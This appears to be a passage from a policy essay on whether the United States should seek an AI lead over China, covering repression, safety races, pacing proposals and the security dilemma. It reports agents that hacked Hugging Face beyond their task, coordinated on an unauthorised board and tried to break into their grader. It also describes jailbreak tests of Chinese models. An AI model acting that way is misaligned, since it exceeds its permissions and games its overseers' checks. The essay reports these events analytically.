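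Fearon's argument is strong against the idea that a lead of months, or even a couple of years, would let anyone conquer a nuclear power. It is weaker against superintelligence that has had a decade to build things, because the countermeasures would then have to work against inventions that nobody can yet describe. Nuclear weapons deter invasion and attacks on a state's survival, but a threat to use them over cloud contracts, technical standards or a quiet intrusion into a power grid would not be believable, so a state could dominate in those areas despite deterrence. Since American nuclear weapons deter as well as Chinese ones, the argument casts the same doubt on the fear that a Chinese lead would end in the conquest of the United States.

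## The argument from an authoritarian rival

Many people who want the United States to lead in AI care less about how much power a lead brings than about who would hold it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will give the country that leads in it great power over its own people and over other countries.
2. If democracies do not lead, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which rules China, will.
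3. The Party would use that power to repress people at home and coerce governments abroad.
4. A lead held by democracies would prevent this at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that democracies, which in practice means the United States, should secure a lead. Whether the premises also support dominance depends mostly on the fourth premise and on how large a lead must be to prevent anything.

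### Three versions, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the technological advantage that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 292 people while killing at least 20,000. He also argues that a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with robots that always obey, and so would never have to fear a coup or an uprising. He worries that a permanent dictatorship would leave people no way to find and correct mistakes, including mistakes about values, and he doesn't claim to know that Western values are the right ones.

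In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente strategy" in response to this worry. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off giving up the competition and taking the same offer. Amodei says the coalition's advantage could be temporary, but a coalition that can get its rivals to stop competing on its terms already dominates them. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

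Anthropic's paper of May 2026 is more cautious in some ways. It says the competition has no finish line and sets out two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American labs release major advances that China can't match until 2029 or 2030. In the bad one, Chinese state hackers have gained access to critical infrastructure in most countries, and cheap Chinese data centres serve a growing part of the world economy. Even then, American models are a few months ahead, roughly as they were in late 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic calls this outcome an "authoritarian triumph" and refers to China overtaking America, but the scenario describes near parity.

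Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded within weeks in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). Ding argues that Anthropic makes seven assumptions without good grounds: that transformative AI will arrive within two years, that it will spread almost immediately, that China will win on adoption if its models are nearly as good as US models, that there are only two possible futures, that the Party would have had first access to a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, that Chinese labs depend on distillation, and that a close race discourages responsible AI. Although Ding compares the company to a church, most of the objections are about evidence.

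### How soon the power would arrive

Anthropic's sense of urgency depends on AI changing the balance of power soon. Ding points out that in January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now expects it by 2028. Ding also doubts that armies could use new capabilities within weeks. Ding studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI also takes ten years or more, export controls look less attractive, because China would have time to build a chip industry that Washington can't restrict.

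AI that helps to build better AI might spread faster than electricity did. Ding considers this possibility and cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a while they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and Ding expects the adjustment to be much harder for a whole economy or army. The experiment is good evidence that organisations have to change before they benefit from AI, but weaker evidence about how long they will need once models make fewer mistakes.

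Surveillance may also be an exception to the pattern of slow adoption. An army has to buy equipment and retrain its units to get much out of a new model, but a government that already collects camera footage and private messages can run the model on the data it has.

### Whether China would be the one to lead

According to Anthropic, China is the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly skilled labs trying to build frontier AI. That makes China the obvious candidate to lead if the United States falls behind. But democracies could also fail to lead because no country is far ahead, and the second premise leaves out this possibility.

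Anthropic's own account makes a Chinese lead look fairly unlikely. If Chinese labs depend on distillation and on smuggled or rented chips as heavily as Anthropic believes, closing these loopholes would widen the American lead, but leaving them open would not obviously put China ahead, since distillation helps only labs that are behind. Ding's reply doesn't settle how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Ding mainly argues that Anthropic, which recently paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations of pirating half a million books, is in a poor position to complain, which is embarrassing for Anthropic but isn't evidence against any of its claims about Chinese labs.

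Aschenbrenner described another way China could take the lead. China had added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so it might build larger data centres, and it could steal American algorithms or finished models. A stolen model that could do AI research would help China far more than distillation does. The direct remedy for theft is better security at American labs, which Aschenbrenner also wants. The labs need it whether their lead is two months or two years.

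Nor is China certain to win on adoption. Ding points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate and that China is much less efficient at sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military. The robot figures that Colin Kahl cited point the other way. China may well be quicker to put AI into factories and slower to put it into offices, in which case neither country would be ahead across the board. (Whether China's leaders are even trying to build superintelligence first is a separate dispute.)

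### Repression at home

The strongest evidence that the Party would misuse AI comes from inside China. In Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that, according to Anthropic, humans alone could not have achieved. Organisations that don't sell AI have reported similar things. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered an app that Xinjiang police used to collect personal details and that flagged people for investigation, sometimes for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases helped to suppress later protests.

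Amodei expects AI to remove one of the last limits on authoritarian governments, which is that they depend on people to carry out their orders. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) argues that there are some orders most people will refuse. A government with powerful AI could read all electronic communications, list everyone who disagrees with it and send armed drones to follow them. The 1989 crackdown in Beijing gives this argument some support. When the Chinese Communist Party sent troops against the protesters, Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Army, refused to lead his men into the city. But the Party removed Xu, and other commanders obeyed, so its dependence on human enforcers did not save the protesters.

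So far, AI has taken over much more surveillance than enforcement. The app in Xinjiang still sent a human officer to someone's door. To do without officers, a government would need enormous numbers of reliable armed robots, and it would still depend on the engineers who maintain them. A few thousand engineers are much easier to watch and to pay well than a few million police, so the danger would be serious long before robots replaced all the police. But this is a forecast, and it applies to any government that has such robots. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the CCP, among those who might misuse it.

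Anthropic adds that Chinese exports of surveillance technology have helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. Ding thinks it is a big leap from there to the spread of authoritarian rule around the world. Ding quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who compare the fear that Chinese infrastructure will make free countries repressive to the mistaken expectation that the internet would make China free. However, they exclude governments that are already authoritarian, which are the most likely customers. A ruler who already wants to track dissidents can probably do it more cheaply with Chinese equipment, even if that equipment doesn't make any free country repressive.

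### From repression at home to coercion abroad

Amodei concedes that the people most likely to suffer from the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI are the Chinese themselves, who have no say in what their government does. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei in the left-wing American magazine Current Affairs, starts from this concession. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people, that whether a country threatens others depends on how aggressive it is, and that the United States is far more aggressive than China. Its examples include Vietnam, the wars that followed the September 11 attacks, the abduction of Venezuela's president and the threat to seize Greenland.

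The distinction is sound, and the American record weakens the case for trusting a country's conduct abroad because it holds elections at home. But the magazine leaves out Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. It also compares the records of two countries that have had very different amounts of power. China has not had America's ability to fight wars on other continents, so the fact that it hasn't fought them is weak evidence about what it would do if it could.

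Aschenbrenner admits he does not know what the CCP intends, so he argues from its record of putting Uyghurs in camps, crushing Hong Kong's freedoms, having police summon the families of people who protest overseas, and threatening Taiwan. Most of this record concerns people whom the CCP already rules or claims to rule. China's conduct towards Taiwan comes close to meeting Walzer's standard for a threat, which requires intent and preparation, but this record does not come close to establishing a plan to dominate the world.

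Repression at home is still relevant to conduct abroad. A government that jails its critics doesn't have to persuade them before it starts a war, and its officials have good reason not to report that the war is going badly. A dominant China would therefore probably be more dangerous than an equally dominant country whose courts, press and elections worked, though no one knows how much more.

The military evidence supports the argument less than it seems to, because it suggests that China wants a capable army, as most large countries do, but not what it would use the army for. According to Anthropic, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has bought commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and assist with hacking. Its strategists hope that AI will let them catch up with the US military and then surpass it. Ding considers much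 of the talk about AI in drones overhyped. Even if the drones work as well as Anthropic fears, buying AI for military use does not set China apart, since Anthropic itself supplies models to American defence and intelligence agencies.

### First access to a model like Mythos

Anthropic's most concrete example is its own Mythos Preview, which can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

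Ding sees "some validity" in this. China's regulations on reporting software vulnerabilities might require a lab to share such a capability with the government. According to a study Ding quotes, the regulations don't make clear who must report or how serious a flaw has to be, and the responsible ministry probably couldn't handle all the reports. The ambiguity probably matters less than Ding suggests, because a Chinese lab would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the Party whatever the regulations required.

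Chinese labs were far from first in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos Preview 57% of the available points on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in Chrome's software. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at its release in June, got 21%. Kimi K3 came out three months after Mythos Preview and scored 32% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it.

Even so, first access is the best part of the case for a lead, because a lead would reduce a specific danger. Software makers are in Arden's position, and Firefox's repairs are evidence that they can use a head start well. Ding is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and notes that many of the systems at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, were already fairly robust. If that is typical, a shorter lead would be enough. Either way, the argument supports a lead in one field for as long as the repairs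 take.

China can make the same argument. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared China to an army still sharpening its swords while the other side has mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents the comparison as evidence of how far ahead Mythos Preview is, but for China it is a reason to want such a model as soon as possible.

### How Chinese models handle dangerous requests

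Anthropic also argues that Chinese labs take fewer precautions than American ones. Its best-known evidence comes from *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs. CAISI sent models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

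The test's design may have widened this gap. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models from their published weights and not through the company's own service. CAISI can't have done the same with GPT-5 or Anthropic's Opus 4, because their makers don't publish the weights. It would have had to reach those models through online services, where the companies can add filters. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describes such an arrangement and warns that Chinese companies' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards. So the difference between 94% and 8% may partly reflect the difference between a bare model and a finished product. The comparison is fair for anyone worried about criminals, who can download the bare model, but it is a less fair measure of how much care each lab takes.

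CAISI also had a political assignment. Trump's Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has since published findings that fit that message less well. In July 2026 it tested GLM-5.2 with 30 malicious requests about hacking, using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model it tested. GLM-5.2 still refused most of the requests, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The two evaluations covered different labs and used different tests, so their results aren't directly comparable, but 94% is no longer a safe estimate for a leading Chinese model.

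GLM-5.2 did worse in other tests. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI also gave it ten longer tasks that required building working attacks on software but had no openly malicious purpose, and it never refused. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such work either. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

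Practice may be changing among leading developers. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 because of the cybersecurity risk. NIST records that Z.ai later released them. Once weights are public, anyone who runs the model can remove its safeguards, and this is equally true of American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

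Poor safeguards are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they have little to do with authoritarian rule. They mainly help criminals and terrorists, and a one-party state could order its labs to improve them. The complaint about open weights is also in tension with the fear of first access, since a lab that publishes a model gives up exclusive use of it, though the Party could still have had the model for some weeks beforehand. Censorship bears more directly on authoritarian influence. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. The bias is in the weights, so it is present wherever the model is used, but other developers can train it out. Ding notes that the American company Perplexity has offered a version of DeepSeek R1 without the censorship.

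### What a democratic lead would prevent

The Chinese Communist Party built its surveillance system in Xinjiang while the United States was ahead in AI, using technology much weaker than today's frontier models. The American lead didn't prevent that, and it is hard to see how a slightly longer lead would prevent a more advanced system. If China gets the frontier models of 2028 by 2030, the Party can then use them on Chinese citizens. The lead would only have delayed this by a year or two for these citizens, whom the argument describes as the main victims.

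Amodei warns that even a balance between equally strong powers could leave the world divided into autocratic spheres, with each power repressing its own population, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But a lead that only protects the democracies leaves the Chinese sphere in place. To help people inside it, the democracies would have to keep powerful AI from the Chinese Communist Party indefinitely or change how China is governed. In 2024 Amodei hoped for something like the second, through AI services that would help dissidents organise and that no dictator could block. Changing how China is governed may be a good cause, but it is a much more ambitious aim than protecting the United States, and a Chinese leader would reasonably regard it as an attack.

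Refusing to sell chips to the Party is easier to justify. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. A country can refuse to equip a police state without wanting to dominate it, and that refusal would be a good reason for export controls even if they did nothing for the American lead.

For these reasons, the argument shows that Chinese dominance would be bad much more convincingly than it shows that only American dominance can avert it. Chinese dominance would be worst for people in China and probably next worst for people in Taiwan, and nobody else could count on being left alone. But Ding is right that Anthropic's two scenarios leave out most of the possibilities. The two countries might stay close in AI capability while each protects its networks, or the United States might keep a modest lead and negotiate limits on the most dangerous uses. Ding also doubts that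 there will be all-American and all-Chinese systems to choose between, since the American company Perplexity, for example, offers subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

To illustrate the omission with invented numbers, suppose that keeping a modest lead leaves a 5% chance of Chinese dominance, and that seeking American dominance cuts this to 2%. Supporters of seeking dominance then have to show that a reduction of three percentage points is worth any extra risk of war or loss of control, as well as the risk that the United States would abuse its position. Anthropic's two scenarios make the reduction look like nearly 100 points.

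Critics think the extra risks are large. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), Max Tegmark argues that the entente strategy goes against American security interests, whatever one's ethical preferences. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a national struggle for survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner fears more likely. Whether the critics are right depends on how a lead affects safety and how China responds, and the argument from an authoritarian rival mostly assumes the answers to both questions.

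Aschenbrenner does have a reason for considering only two outcomes. If the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, and if any agreement to hold back would collapse because either side could break away and win within months, then one country will dominate, and American dominance may be the only alternative to Chinese dominance. Amodei similarly worries about a leader whose AI builds ever better AI until nobody can catch up. Anthropic's paper can't easily use this defence, because it denies that the competition has a finish line after which one side has won for good. Without a finish line, China has not won whether it is a few months behind or briefly ahead, and in either case the United States could go on repairing its networks, arming Taiwan and bargaining.

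## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

A second security argument for American leadership is that a lead would give developers time to make AI safe. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system far more capable than its makers will do what they intend. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and solving it may take more time than a developer in a close race can spare. A country well ahead of its rivals could pause development for some months, make its systems safe and still not fall behind. The argument depends on how close the nearest rival is, so it would apply equally if that rival were a democracy.

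In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it for safety. At a critical moment in an intelligence explosion, the country might need to wait six months for better evidence that its systems are safe, or to move a large share of its computing power from capability research to alignment. He thinks a two-year lead would make this possible, but that with a two-month lead the country would almost certainly rush ahead for fear that China would get superintelligence first.

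Anthropic makes a more everyday version of the argument. It expects that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate over safety rules. It hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it says would give democracies "critical breathing room". But by this it means room to set the world's rules for AI, which a country could do without slowing down.

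### Three conditions

A lead in AI improves safety only if it is longer than the delay that safety work requires, if rivals don't close the gap during that delay, and if whoever holds the lead is willing to use it for safety work.

If a country is nine months ahead and pauses for six while its rival continues at its usual speed, the lead shrinks to three months. If the rival also gains four months by copying the leader's work, the leader ends up a month behind.

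The timing of the copying also matters. If the rival copies at the end of the pause, when it is three months behind, it can only catch up, because copying cannot put it ahead. If it copies at the start, it cuts the gap to five months, and six months of its own research then put it a month ahead. A leader that plans to pause should therefore secure its models first.

That would be hard to do quickly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a well-resourced state that made the theft a priority. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of fixes are very unlikely to get them to four or five. A spy who stole the whole model on the first day of the pause would wipe out the lead at once, and the rival could then spend six months improving the model while its makers did not.

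Even without any copying, the American lead of about four to eight months is barely enough for Aschenbrenner's six-month delay, which would leave the United States somewhere between two months ahead and two months behind.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical model of the idea that a bigger lead makes the winner safer. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

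A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which everyone knows everyone's capability, and call the gap between the top two teams Δ. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the runner-up can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the runner-up would have to take fewer precautions than the leader by more than Δ, so it could expect at most *s* − Δ. That isn't worth doing as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses exactly that level:

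*s* = Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ/*e* is greater than 1).

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. Doubling the gap raises this to 60%, which illustrates Aschenbrenner's argument, but halving the enmity has the same effect. If a policy increases both the gap and the enmity by a fifth, the chance stays at 30%.

The surprising result concerns information. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, worked out from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

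| What the teams know | *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Risk is always lowest when a team knows nothing about its position. Such a team gains only a little by cutting precautions, and it bears the extra risk whenever it wins. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut them. When enmity is at its highest, teams that know only their own capability are also safer than teams that know everyone's, but this can reverse when enmity is lower, as the second column shows. Adding teams usually raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, the 42% in the first column becomes 67%.

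By this reasoning, every published estimate that China is only weeks behind makes the race a little more dangerous. But secrecy also makes it harder to build trust, as the paper acknowledges, so this is not much of a reason to stop publishing them. Complete ignorance is no longer possible anyway. In 2013 a research team might have had no idea how close it was to powerful AI, but companies now test their models constantly.

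The model leaves out a lot. In it, all teams are equally hostile to each other and choose their precautions simultaneously, with no chance to watch and respond over time. Teams don't copy each other, so a lead always survives. The race also ends with the first powerful AI, so the runner-up never builds one.

The model's most convenient assumption is that the leader always uses its lead for safety. The leader in the model knows the exact risk of disaster and would suffer from one as much as anyone, so it takes every precaution its lead allows. A real company may underestimate the risk, or may earn billions from each month it saves.

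### Getting the lead in the first place

A country can get ahead by developing AI faster, but it then also reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. Suppose it would reach them in 24 months at its normal pace, but it hurries and reaches them in 18, which puts it six months further ahead of its rival. If it then pauses for six months to make its systems safe, it resumes development in month 24, when it would have reached those capabilities without hurrying.

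The country has gained something, because it had more advanced models during those six months. Many researchers think alignment work depends on having such models, both to study and to use as assistants. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the country gave up research time to get them. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability. Laws, institutions and diplomacy also take time, and better models can't speed them up much.

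Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against the view that a country should race, out of self-interest, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at least as able as the best humans at every mental task. For much of the paper they grant that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. They still think racing is a mistake, partly because it undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities and hidden aims. These tests are useful only if somebody can stop development when a model fails, and a country in a race has the least freedom to do that. Even perfect alignment would address only one of the five dangers they list. The others include deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI and a preventive war started by whoever is about to lose the race.

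They score the choice two countries face over whether to race. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. They first lower each country's score in a two-way race from 2 to 1, to reflect the extra danger. Racing is still the better choice after this change, because 1 is more than 0. They then lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres, so the winner may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone.

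With these scores, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races. The scores only rank the outcomes, so they support only limited conclusions, but they show how much the case for holding back depends on the further claim that a country which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe this, and they decline to say what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless.

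The objection is strongest against a lead gained by developing AI faster. A lead that comes from protecting models from theft doesn't bring dangerous AI any closer, and it makes a later pause more likely to work. Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety should therefore care more about preventing theft than about speeding up development.

### The summer of 2026

The leaders got a reason to slow down in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks hacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on a shared message board nobody had authorised. The three investigators, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. OpenAI didn't know at the time that its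 agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident is some evidence against the view that a national lead naturally produces caution. The United States was ahead of China, and the failure happened at one of the companies responsible for that lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons to slow down. The first was the incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The second reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Companies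 would first let outside evaluators work inside them, then agree on common limits with other companies in democracies. Finally, governments would seek coordination with China.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk. This is the best reason to keep a lead until late in development and then use it to slow down. But a year or two is longer than the entire American lead, so the lead alone would not give the United States that much time. Amodei says coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the lead, which can be true only if China also slows down, by agreement or because it can't get the chips.

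### What Anthropic has given up

The second essay revealed that Anthropic had held back its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law require such waits of all frontier companies, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days.

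The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks is a fair share of a lead of four to eight months. The delay moves one training run, while the research that improves later models continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

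The waiting periods would cause longer delays. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the takeoff, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from one group's model and are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, the longer wait would cause about the largest delay that the present American lead could cover.

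Critics thought the offer far too small. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50. He revised that figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Six generations of models, each with a 14-day wait, would add only 84 days.

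A more general doubt is whether a company will ever give up much of its lead for safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but notes that it had not stopped Anthropic from preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Karpf wrote this in September, before the training delay, which counts somewhat against the prediction. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the new measures. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently didn't think the company was giving up its position. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the company only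 sometimes does the right thing when it goes against its own interests.

Anthropic's motives may matter less than its position. The lead over China belongs to the United States, and no company can use it alone. If Anthropic stopped for six months, it would fall behind OpenAI and Google long before it fell behind Moonshot, and the country's best AI would keep improving without it. A rule that bound all the American companies would remove that problem, since each could slow down without losing ground to the others. Amodei said in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. The third condition therefore depends more on whether the US government requires all the companies to slow down than on the motives of the leading company.

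### "A gift to China"

The most common objection to making everyone wait is that China won't. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sees two ways to win the AI race: own the open-weight models everyone else builds on, or reach superintelligence first. Leavy thinks pacing threatens both. Inspections and the power to withdraw a dangerous model are hard to apply to open-weight models, because nobody can recall a model people have already downloaded. China already leads in open-weight models, with three billion downloads of its Qwen models in six months.

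Leavy is probably right that strict rules would hold back American open-weight models. The resulting loss of influence would have to be weighed against whatever harm the rules prevented. For superintelligence, the effect of a delay depends on its length. If China is four to eight months behind, a two-month delay would not give it the lead, but a unilateral two-year pause very likely would.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the American lead over China should be measured in computing power rather than months, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much. A pause would shorten the lead in months, but the United States would keep its chips. As AI takes over more of the research, those chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, so the United States could speed up again after a pause and might lose little or no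 time. Mowshowitz reports a similar answer from Amodei, who says that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

This is a good answer as long as the chip advantage lasts. But chips reach Chinese labs through smuggling and foreign data centres, and Parrack discusses what would happen if export controls failed during a slowdown. The answer also makes the safety argument depend on constraining China, whereas the simple version only requires the United States to slow itself down. If the United States can pause without losing its lead because it limits how fast China can go, China has no reason to regard the pause as restraint.

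### When the rival arrives

Even a pause that works perfectly makes only the leader's AI safe. In the nine-month example, the rival reaches the same dangerous capabilities three months after the leader resumes, possibly with no precautions. The leader can share its safety methods and hope the rival uses them, rely on its own AI for defence, or try to make the rival accept limits.

Aschenbrenner chooses limits, calling in Situational Awareness for the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it used its military power to help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Once it was clear that America would win, it would offer China noninterference and a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for accepting the rules. Those terms may be generous, but like Amodei's entente strategy, the plan works only if China has no real choice but to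 accept them. It therefore requires American dominance, which goes well beyond the few spare months that the argument originally sought.

Lifland draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. It therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. The group would have the United States resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. No one has proposed a lead as long as 14 years, so such a delay would need either China's consent or enough power to make that consent unnecessary.

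## How a rival responds, and whether agreement is possible

Whether China agrees to any slowdown depends partly on how its leaders see American policy. They have to plan for what the United States could do with a large lead, whatever American officials promise. If they respond by speeding up their own programme, stealing more American AI technology or preparing to attack, the United States could end up further ahead but less safe.

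### The security dilemma

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the standard account of this problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that how bad the dilemma is depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has it when destroying the other side's forces is easier than protecting one's own, or when striking first is better than waiting. The second is whether states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. A fortress can't invade a neighbour, but a tank division can either defend a border or cross it. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

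| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Measures look alike** | Most dangerous: even peaceful states threaten each other | A dilemma exists, but states can become safe without endangering others much |
| **Measures look different** | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but aggressors have an easy time | Safest |

Leaders' beliefs about these variables matter as much as the facts. In 1914, European governments thought attackers had the advantage and hurried to mobilise before their neighbours did, but the trench warfare that followed favoured defenders.

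With AI, the balance between attack and defence varies by field. Biology probably favours attackers, since releasing one engineered pathogen is much easier than protecting a whole population from it. Nuclear deterrence favours defenders, at least if Fearon is right about countermeasures. In software, the balance may change over time. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2021) that when both sides invest more, attackers can gain at first and defenders later. While both sides have mediocre tools for finding flaws, the attacker will find some that the defender missed, but once both have tools that find nearly every flaw, the defender can fix those flaws before releasing the software. Firefox may be approaching that stage, but a water company that hasn't updated its control system since 2009 is far from it.

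Jervis's other variable is whether offence can be told apart from defence, and with AI this is hard to tell in almost every field. Arden's neighbour could not see whether Arden was patching or attacking, because both use the same model on the same chips. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could therefore both believe they were ahead and both expect to win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

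For now, AI in cyber operations belongs in the most dangerous of the four situations. A declared policy of dominance makes this worse. Chinese analysts who are unsure of an American data centre's purpose might give it the benefit of the doubt, but that is harder to do when the American president has said that the United States must be unchallenged.

### The Manhattan trap

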